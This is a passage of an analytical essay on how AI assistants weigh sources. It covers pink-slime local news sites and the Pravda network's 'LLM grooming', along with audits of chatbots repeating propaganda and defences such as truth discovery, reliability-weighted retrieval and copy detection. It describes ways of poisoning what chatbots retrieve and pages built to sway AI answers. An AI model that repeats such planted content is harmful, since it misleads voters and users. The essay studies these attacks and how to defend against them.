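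*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the economics of reputation, lists four factors that determine how well reputation disciplines a seller: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how quickly buyers learn from results and tell one another, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand depends on reputation. A campaign's imitation newspaper does badly on the last two, because a sponsor pays for it regardless of whether readers trust it, and it has to last only until election day. The Columbia Journalism Review found that 92 mailers attacking or promoting candidates in Michigan cited one short-lived site, the *Main Street Sentinel*, 69 times.

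AI assistants now also cite these sites. On September 25, 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico Magazine*, *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

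ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers. Copilot and Perplexity did so in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had published much more often, so this gap doesn't show that the chatbots favoured the left.

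The overall rate probably overstates what ordinary voters would see, since the prompts involved the sites NewsGuard was looking for. NewsGuard also gains from alarming results because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The choice of prompts is less likely to explain the missing labels, because an answer that cites a partisan site could identify who runs it whatever the question was.

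A month later, a separate investigation by Huo (2026), *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found the same problem. Huo asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten imitation local newspapers in a group of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. Huo could not find out who ran the sites, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting them, so an AI system need not be misled by such sites.

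McCann may well have had the most detailed plan. The *Beacon* could mislead voters without printing anything false, because a reader who took it for a newspaper would assume it had looked at his opponents too.

### One claim on hundreds of sites

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories while posing as news outlets. A French government agency exposed it in 2024. Marchl and colleagues report that its nearly 300 active sites published 6.3 million articles in 2025. The Decoder reported that one of the sites attracted fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A site with so few readers has little to lose if they stop trusting it, and the network would still have hundreds of others.

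In March 2025 NewsGuard argued that the network was really trying to reach chatbots, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported. Millions of its articles might enter the text companies use to train models, or fill the results when an assistant searches the web. Researchers call this LLM grooming. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and found that 33% of their answers repeated the stories.

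Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, that chatbots cite Pravda mainly on topics where there is little else to cite, which researchers call data voids. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood. Most of the others were more cautious, but about a third presented the Pravda story as one side of conflicting reports.

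All 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in response to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. This fits the data-void explanation, but the test was not strong. Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, so about 26 of the 34 citations would have come from narrow prompts even if prompt type made no difference. Nearly all the citations also came from Copilot, and repeated answers from the same chatbot are not independent evidence.

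Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions meant to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These choices could account for much of the gap between 33% and 5%. But the two teams used different questions and chatbots, so neither figure shows how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general.

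The explanations are compatible. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, gave the data-void explanation himself in October 2024, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and the website Ridl argues that the European researchers' findings do not contradict NewsGuard's. A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, such as 450 monthly deaths on the Tisza. Until a fact-checker notices the story, only the propagandist's sites will have written about it.

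They differ on whether the network's size matters. If chatbots cite Pravda only because nothing else is available, a dozen articles might have the same effect as six million. None of these audits varied the number of articles, so they can't show whether it matters. Schuster and colleagues' experiments on repetition suggest that extra copies could matter when the model receives several at once.

Later audits also had mixed results. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of 300 answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded pro-Russian material. Only two links led to Pravda sites, so openly Russian outlets such as RT, which a model can recognise by name alone, may be a bigger problem than disguised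 ones.

Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of answers to typical prompts in April 2026, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In earlier audits, it had cited such media 4% of the time. But the 15% was three answers out of 20, and two fewer would have made it 5%.

The language of a question matters too. NewsGuard's Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China false claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to state influence over Mandarin-language websites. This resembles the data-void explanation, except that here a government helps keep reliable reporting scarce.

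### Chatbots compared with search engines

An assistant that sometimes repeats propaganda could still be better than a list of links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two with NewsGuard's help. The researchers took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

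Chatbots debunked foreign propaganda narratives about three-quarters of the time in a test described by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. They failed to challenge the narratives at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of those they addressed.

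Both measures were lenient. A results page passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if several others did. A chatbot avoided a complete failure if it challenged the story anywhere in its answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed the false story about Ukrainian soldiers to *Le Point* and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. One of the four search engines, Yandex, is Russian, which may have made search look worse. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

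The chatbots also had an advantage that assistants often lack, because NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every narrative. Fact-checks seem to help a lot. In research by Morgan Wack and others, described by Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest.

This may help explain why chatbots did well against foreign propaganda and badly with partisan local sites. Journalists have written about Russian influence campaigns for years, but hardly anyone had written about the *Kalamazoo Beacon* when ChatGPT cited it. The tests also counted different things. NPR would count an answer that debunked a Russian story as a success even if the answer cited the site that spread the story. NewsGuard's election audit counted citations of partisan sites whether or not the answer was accurate.

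### Names for sale

A publisher can also buy a reputation that someone else has earned. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers do not see when a name changes owners. He shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a respected name earns a premium of 10 each period, and income next period is worth 0.9 as much as income now. An honest newcomer could build an equally good name in two periods. Buying one saves them only the premiums they would miss in the meantime, which are worth 10 + 9, or 19. A dishonest newcomer can never build a good name but can use a bought one until readers catch on. If the chance of exposure is 30% in each period, the name is worth:

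10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 27

The dishonest newcomer can therefore outbid the honest one for the name, even before counting any gain from lying. The name's clean record shows the honesty of its previous owner, who has since sold it.

The result changes if building a reputation takes longer or readers find out sooner. If an honest newcomer would need five periods, the name is worth about 41 to that newcomer, who wins the bidding. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, reach a similar conclusion about doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can see that a new doctor has taken over. A bad doctor who bought a good practice would soon lose its most profitable patients, while a good doctor would keep them. Good doctors therefore pay more for good practices, and patients can reasonably stay after a sale.

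After a site is sold, an assistant should still give the site's old reputation some weight on subjects where readers would quickly notice errors, such as sports results, but much less on subjects where they wouldn't, such as medical treatments.

A company that is about to close normally has no future sales to protect, but the chance to sell its name can give it a reason to stay honest. But in Marvel and Ye's model in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (2008), firms that can sell their trademarks earn smaller premiums for good performance while they are active, and everyone ends up worse off.

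A buyer can sometimes get a website's name without the company behind it. When an owner stops paying for a web address, anyone may register it, and links from other sites still point there. *Wired* reported in 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had taken over the address of The Hairpin, a women's website that had closed, and filled it with AI-generated articles. Google's spam policies forbid buying expired domains mainly to manipulate search rankings, such as by putting casino pages on a former elementary school's site. In such cases, no honest owner is left to protect the name or complain.

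### Pages for rent

Some reputable sites let other companies publish on them for a fee or a share of the income. Google calls this site reputation abuse when the main purpose is to exploit the host's search ranking. One of its examples is an educational site that hosts another company's reviews of payday loans. The policy, announced in 2024, allows ordinary syndicated news, such as a Reuters story in a local newspaper.

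Unlike a forged logo, a rented page puts the host's reputation at risk, because the host agreed to publish it, but that risk may be very small. In the earlier example, a publisher with future premiums worth 90 and a 5% chance of exposure had an expected loss of 4.5 from a false report. It would therefore gain by renting out a page for 5, even if it knew the page was false. The company that wrote the page loses only the fee, and may recover it if the page earns money before anyone complains.

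Google can push these pages down in its results or remove them. Its AI features rely on its search ranking, so they should benefit, but an assistant that uses another search engine may not. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under this policy when they carried commercial partners' content.

### Pages written for chatbots

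Many publishers now adjust their pages to appear in AI answers, as they have long done to rank well in search engines. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues built a test set of 10,000 queries and measured how much of an AI answer drew on a page before and after they rewrote it. Changes such as adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. These features make a page look well researched, but dishonest publishers can add them as easily as honest ones.

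Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) reached a different conclusion in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models web pages that took opposite sides on disputed questions. The models mostly followed the pages most relevant to the question and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone. The two studies measured different things, since a model can quote a page at length without accepting its conclusion. Both used models that are now old.

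Relevance explains a case from the 2026 midterms. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI agents and intended partly for chatbots. The *Washington Post* asked six companies' assistants for a voter's guide for an address in every US county. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. The site contained many errors, such as merging two candidates named Robert Garcia, and Copilot repeated a false statement about an Ohio senator's record.

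The Ballot Brief was not a fake. Its founder used his own name and changed how the site worked when the *Post* told him about its mistakes. The site did not pose as a newspaper either, yet chatbots cited it heavily, probably because it had a page for almost every candidate. Ballotpedia, an established rival with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT by accident.

This makes it hard to tell how much looking like a newspaper helped the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. ChatGPT may have cited it because it looked like a real newspaper, or because it contained more information about McCann's policies than any other source. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same articles under a newspaper's name and under a campaign's name. If the model cited the campaign's version just as often, teaching it to recognise false newspapers would not be enough.

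### Defences

Checking who owns a site addresses the problem most directly, because it shows who stands to lose if the site publishes a falsehood. Two new publications covered Alaska's Senate race in 2026. The *Juneau Independent*, a local outlet, reported that American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent* and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent* also had to explain that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. An assistant that found this report could have told voters who was behind each publication, which was not clear from the names.

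Public records can also help. The New York Sun notes that a lawyer's firm had registered American Independent Media as a nonprofit five days before a group of its sites went online. But a record may lead only to a company with no other business. The Columbia Journalism Review found that a rudimentary site called the *Morning Mirror* listed its owner as Star Spangled Media LLC, but a reader learns little from that name. Even a named company has nothing to lose in a lawsuit if it has no money.

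An assistant's inability to identify a source's owner matters less for claims that are easy to check, such as recalls, than for an account of a candidate's private conduct.

Signed provenance is meant to prevent imitation. A publisher uses a secret digital key to sign a photograph, video or article, and anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A forger could copy *Le Point*'s logo but not its signature. However, a missing signature means little until signing is common. If a video attributed to *Le Point* had a 50% chance of being genuine and the magazine signed 30% of its videos, a missing signature would lower that chance only to 41%. If the magazine signed 99%, the chance would fall to about 1%.

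A signature also cannot show that a report is true or fair. If the operators of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* signed every article, the signatures would confirm only that the articles came from the *Beacon*.

Assistants could also discount new domains. *The Alaska Independent* had registered its website less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. Suppose that 10% of the local news sites an assistant finds are fronts, and that 80% of fronts but only 5% of genuine sites are less than a year old. A new site then has a 64% chance of being a front. That justifies a closer look, but excluding every new site would also exclude many honest start-ups and encourage fakers to buy older addresses. To counter such purchases, an assistant could count a site's age from its last change of owner or subject, where it can detect one.

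Lists of known offenders are easier to use. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Maristany de las Casas proposes that AI companies share a list of state-attributed sources and either block them or label their ownership. NewsGuard sells a filter that limits a model to publishers the company considers acceptable, and another that supplies a fact-check when a question matches a known false claim. Such lists work only after someone has discovered the source. After the *Post* told OpenAI about the Ballot Brief, ChatGPT's rate of citing the site fell from 22% to 4% in a second round of tests, but Claude began linking to it frequently in the same round.

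An assistant also needs to find good sources as well as avoid bad ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about same-day BBC reporting, including some questions with false premises. The best model at detecting false premises caught 80% of them, but another that caught only 59% gave more accurate answers because it found better information. Similarly, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models checked political claims well when they had a curated collection of fact-checks, but recommended caution about commercial chatbots that lack one.

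Tracing a claim to its first publisher, as Origgi recommends, can expose several kinds of fake. Claude could have searched *Le Point*'s website and found no report about deserters. In the NPR test, ChatGPT did something similar when it warned that the number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Tracing can also reveal laundering, as when ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. In the recall case, it could show that fifty websites had taken the 400,000 figure from one anonymous page.

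## How can reputation be combined with track record and independent evidence?

Even a publisher that buys a respected name has to make accurate claims to build a good track record. Nobody can check the past claims of millions of websites by hand, but computer scientists have developed methods, called truth discovery, that estimate the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together.

### Truth discovery

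A truth discovery method usually starts by treating all sources as equally accurate. It then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

1. Estimate which claims are true, giving more weight to sources that seem more accurate.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy from the share of its claims that now seem true.

Suppose four websites, A, B, C and D, reported on ten past recalls. A and B gave the same figure every time. C and D each matched them on three recalls and gave unique figures on the other seven. On an eleventh recall, A reports 40,000 heaters, C and D report 400,000, and B reports nothing.

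In the first round each site has one vote. A and B win the ten earlier recalls, but 400,000 wins the eleventh by two votes to one. A has now been on the winning side in 10 of 11 recalls (91%), and C and D in 4 of 11 each (36%). In the second round the sites vote with these percentages as weights. A's weight of 91 exceeds the combined 73 of C and D, so the answer changes to 40,000. A's estimated accuracy then rises to 100%, C's and D's fall to 27%, and later rounds don't change the results.

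The method works without being given the correct figures because accurate sites agree with one another, while inaccurate ones tend to make different mistakes. It fails if the inaccurate sites make the same mistakes. If C and D had copied all their figures from a fifth site, the three sites would have outvoted A and B on seven of the ten past recalls. The method would then have rated C and D 100% accurate, and A and B 30% or less.

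### Google's test on the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts from more than two billion pages. Each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

The programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the method also had to estimate whether a page really stated each fact. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying reliability together extract "American" 12 times and "Kenyan" 12 times, so a simple count is tied. The method breaks the tie by giving less weight to results from programs that often disagree with the others.

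Google's researchers could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites this way. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, which is based on links from other sites. The researchers then checked ten facts from each of 100 randomly chosen sites with trust scores above 0.9 out of 1. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on the same scale. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, yet all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. The careful hobbyist who logs recalls under a pseudonym would do much better under this system than under one that rewards fame.

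The test does not show how often the method gives good sites low scores, because the researchers did not take a comparable sample of low-scoring sites. The gossip sites came from a list of the most popular ones, so their high PageRank is unsurprising.

A high score may also reflect facts that hardly anyone could get wrong. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because they offered too few non-trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, can be right thousands of times by listing each film's language as Hindi, which is little evidence of whether it would report a recall accurately. Another problem is that about three-quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five facts. One version of the method pooled such pages with others from the same site, which gives a careful page and a careless one the same score, as a domain rating does.

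The method also assumed that websites do not copy one another. The researchers knew that many do, but detecting copying among billions of pages was still an unsolved problem.

### Reliability-Aware RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapts truth discovery to assistants that answer from documents. Its system, Reliability-Aware RAG, keeps each source's documents separate. Before the system is used, a language model answers a set of test questions, each once from each source. Software replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know" and groups answers that mean the same thing.

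The sources then vote on each question, with equal weights at first. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning answers. Its weight in the next round is:

N × w − 1

Each source's weight is the number of sources times the source's accuracy, minus one. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its vote counts slightly against whatever it supports. For each question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant material, then takes a weighted vote among those four. In a test with 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

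The researchers also tested the system on nine artificial sources, some of which gave true information 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered correctly.

| Unreliable sources | Equal votes | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

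The estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones, even when most sources were unreliable. Accuracy still dropped because each source covered only 60% of the questions, leaving 16% that neither of the two good sources covered.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers built the bad sources. They picked each bad source's false answers at random from nine possibilities, so two sources that were both wrong agreed only one time in nine. Seven real websites that copied the same false story would agree every time, and the system would probably rate them as the reliable ones.

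Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News to find evidence. They estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with the 16.5% that fact-checkers had found. The estimate for a second politician was 54%, compared with an actual figure of 61%, and the estimate for an account that posts breaking news was 66%, compared with 74%. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, so there was plenty of published evidence about them. Fact-checkers also choose doubtful claims to check, so the 16.5% figure doesn't represent everything the first politician said.

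### Telling the model about its sources

Other methods describe each source to the model and let it do the weighing. Ruotong Pan and colleagues introduced an early version, credibility-aware generation, in 2024. They labelled documents as high or low in credibility based on the sources' reputations, and taught models to take account of the labels. Hwang and colleagues object that reputation-based labels do not work for obscure sources, and that a reputable source is not necessarily reliable.

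A written background check gives the model more information about a source than a label does. To see whether software could write one, Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 reports on news organisations from Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-3.5 with a search engine recovered only 26% of the facts in them. It most often left out people, like an outlet's editor, but it also missed information a reader would want, such as funding sources and failed fact-checks.

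Even these incomplete checks seemed to help. Eleven researchers compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single document, with and without a background check on the document's publisher. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. They also rated the answers with the check as less misleading (1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers were judging how the answers read, and an answer that criticises its source may seem more trustworthy without being more accurate.

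Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), measured how accurately three models judged whether claims were true when sources disagreed. They collected 611 claims for which a Google search returned pages on both sides. For example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that he called the story fake. The researchers introduced expert ratings of the sources at different stages of the process.

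| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Rank passages partly by credibility | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Give the model a background check with each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Ranking by credibility made all three models worse, probably because the most credible page often lacks the relevant evidence. Background checks helped every model, but only by one or two points. Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%, about as well as the best model. Unlike such a program, Mistral recognised some true claims, but the results give little reason to expect that knowing about sources will settle most conflicts.

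### Finding the copies

All these methods require knowing which sources are independent. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software broke each article into overlapping five-word sequences and flagged pairs of articles from different outlets that shared at least about 60% of these sequences. It found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is higher because many matching articles were not in the sample.

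Agency copy accounted for only 52 of the 150 flagged pairs that the researchers classified. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material, 8 repeated a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

The software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. To catch these, Metales and colleagues measured the share of names, numbers and quotations in the later article that did not appear in the earlier one. A reporter who investigates separately usually finds a new witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly repeats the old ones. Treating articles with less than 40% new items as copies caught 91% of the machine rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists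 had written from the same agency story or press release, because journalists tend to add details.

Removing copied reports can greatly reduce how many false claims a model accepts. The researchers asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC reduced this to 55%, perhaps because identical text from three rivals looks suspicious. In a later test, the researchers inserted false claims into real articles. Showing Phi-4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of false claims from more than half to 9%, but also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

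A determined liar can still get past software that detects copied text. If the software catches each copy 92% of the time, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, and any copy it misses will look like a second source. Two websites can also agree on a lie and write it up separately, which leaves no copied text to find.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model which reports share a source, but models do not always use this information well. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after one report. When told that three reports were reprints of a single story, it accepted none of them and also rejected true claims. It should have treated the three reprints like one report, but it seems to have taken the note about reprints as a warning.

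Newer models can combine related reports almost perfectly if they are given all the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how reliable and how closely related the reports were. In one version, three agreeing reports from the same source carried as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64. An instruction to count each source only once made the two stronger models less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and ignored good evidence. But on the web nobody supplies these numbers, so an assistant has to estimate them from signs such as shared wording and ownership.

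### The recall case in numbers

In the recall case, Reuters reports 40,000 heaters and five small websites report 400,000. Assume that one figure is right and that both were equally likely before anyone reported them. If Reuters gives the right figure in 90% of such cases, its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, in favour of 40,000. If each small site is right 60% of the time, its report has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, in favour of 400,000.

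If the five sites investigated independently, the odds in favour of 40,000 are:

9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 1.2

That is a probability of about 54%. If four of the sites copied the fifth, only one of the five reports counts, so the odds are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, a probability of about 86%.

Real sites often fall between the two cases, for example when each rewrites the same press release but one of them also telephones the manufacturer. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for the number of independent sources that k related ones are worth:

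k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. The formula is exact only when the errors follow a bell curve, but it is a reasonable approximation here.

| Correlation between the five sites' errors | Independent sites they are worth | Probability of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 82% |
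| 1 | 1 | 86% |

Even a modest correlation between the sites brings the probability most of the way to what it would be if they were copies. Checking whether the sites are related therefore helps the assistant more than rating each one more precisely. If each site were right two-thirds of the time instead of 60%, the probability that 40,000 is correct would be 22% with independent sites but still 82% with copies.

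The regulator's notice would matter more than any of this. Suppose the assistant finds a notice that gives 400,000, and such a notice is 100 times as likely if that figure is right as it is if Reuters's figure is right. The odds in favour of Reuters would fall from 6 to 1 to 6 to 100, which is a probability of about 6% that Reuters is right.

### Stakes as a starting estimate

If a source has a long record of checked claims, an assistant can base a figure like the 90% for Reuters on that record. For a new source, the assistant could start with an estimate that accounts for the source's reputational stakes and gradually replace it as evidence arrives.

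An assistant can combine reputation with track record by treating its starting estimate of a source's accuracy as a short imaginary record. Suppose it expects a newspaper with a lot to lose to be right 80% of the time, and counts this as 8 correct claims out of 10. It gives a pseudonymous hobbyist 5 out of 10. It then adds the real claims it checks to each record. If the newspaper gets 60 of its next 100 claims right, its estimated accuracy falls to 68 ÷ 110, or 62%. If the hobbyist gets 97 right, the estimate rises to 102 ÷ 110, or 93%. The newspaper's next report then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, and the hobbyist's about 13.

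The length of the imaginary record determines how long stakes keep their influence. With a length of 10, the hobbyist needs 15 correct claims in a row to match an untested newspaper. With a length of 100, the hobbyist needs 150. The strong form of the proposal, which weights sources by stakes alone, amounts to an infinitely long imaginary record that no real one could outweigh. The right length depends on how well stakes predict accuracy. A short record seems better, because nobody appears to have measured this directly and domain ratings, which partly reflect reputation, distinguish poorly between ordinary outlets.

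The starting estimate should also depend on how easily readers can check the claim. For the same newspaper, an assistant might start at 80% for a recall figure but at 50% for a claim about an official's private opinions.

A source's record on one kind of claim is also weaker evidence about its reliability on another. Suppose the newspaper was right about 90 of 100 recalls, and the assistant counts each recall as a tenth of a claim when judging reports of private opinions. Starting from an assumed record of 5 right out of 10, it estimates the newspaper's reliability on those reports as (5 + 9) ÷ (10 + 10), or 70%. Counting the recalls in full would have given 86%. Both weights are guesses, but counting the recalls in full makes the newspaper look reliable on a subject where nobody has tested it.

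A source's interests can make one of its statements much stronger evidence than another, so a single score for the source can't represent the strength of both. Suppose a manufacturer wants its recalls to look small. When it recalls 40,000 heaters, it reports that figure 95% of the time and mistakenly reports 400,000 the other 5%. When it recalls 400,000, it admits this half the time and otherwise claims 40,000. A claim of 40,000 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, while an admission of 400,000 has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10.

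This is also where stakes can have the most effect. If the manufacturer must file its figure with a regulator, and the threat of a fine reduces false claims of 40,000 from 50% to 5%, the ratio for that figure rises from 1.9 to 19.

### Answering, reporting disagreement and withholding judgement

An assistant should check whether two figures really conflict before weighing them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search that returns vitamin D guidelines of 400 units from 2010 and 600 to 800 units from 2020. The newer guideline has replaced the older one, so the publishers' reputations are irrelevant. Similarly, a manufacturer could recall 40,000 heaters in March and extend the recall to 400,000 in June.

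If the conflict is real, whether to give a single answer depends on the odds and on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a wrong answer is c times as bad as a right answer is good, and saying nothing is neutral. Giving the more probable figure is worthwhile only if the odds in its favour are greater than c. With odds of 6 to 1, the assistant could answer "40,000" to someone who is curious about the recall, for whom c might be 2, but it should not give that answer to a journalist about to publish the figure, for whom c might be 10. With odds of 1.2 to 1, it should give a single figure to almost no one.

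Reporting the disagreement is often better than giving either figure alone. The assistant could write that Reuters reports 40,000, while five smaller sites that appear to have copied one another report 400,000. This gives the journalist something to investigate. Someone who owns one of the heaters needs a different answer, because even a 14% chance that the recall is ten times larger is a good reason to look up the model number on the regulator's website.

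Withholding judgement makes sense when there is little evidence on any side, as when the only report of a recall comes from an anonymous page. A probability near 50% could mean either that evidence is scarce or that strong sources contradict each other, so some researchers have models track the two separately. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) turns unresolved disagreement between documents, which an ordinary average would hide, into a stated uncertainty. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measures the conflict between a model's memory and the documents it retrieves, and uses this to help the model decide when to abstain. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) proposes showing users the model's confidence for each source, so they can see, for instance, that Google's results support a claim and Wikipedia does not.

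Copies of a report can lead a model to answer when it should not. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, some models could reply "unsure". Phi-4 did so for 68% of false claims after one report, but for only 4% after three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 89% to 41%. An assistant should therefore remove copies before it decides whether it has enough evidence to answer.

People also find it hard to judge claims when the evidence conflicts. Ge and colleagues asked four researchers to do this, and the researchers were right only about half the time, partly because they often answered "unsure". Background checks on the sources barely changed their accuracy.

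### Will a model favour sources that agree with it?

An assistant that rates sources by their accuracy must first decide which claims are accurate, and it may do so from memory. Critics can object that this is circular, because the assistant will give more weight to sources that agree with it and then treat their agreement as confirmation.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its opinion on each of ten subjects, and a website contradicts it on all ten. Assume that good websites are right 90% of the time and poor ones half the time. A good website would contradict the model on 26% of subjects (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) and a poor one on 50%, so each contradiction roughly halves the odds that the website is good. If the odds start even, ten contradictions reduce them to about 1 to 700. This is reasonable if the model's ten opinions are independent of one another. But if the website is reporting things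 that changed after the model's training ended, all ten opinions are wrong for the same reason, and the model will mistake an up-to-date website for a poor one.

When a report contradicts facts they know, models seem to resist legitimate updates about as much as false claims. Metales and colleagues gave models both kinds of report. After seeing three copies of a report, Phi-4 accepted 24% of the false claims and 20% of the updates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% and 11%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's mistakes more often when those mistakes match answers they already find plausible.

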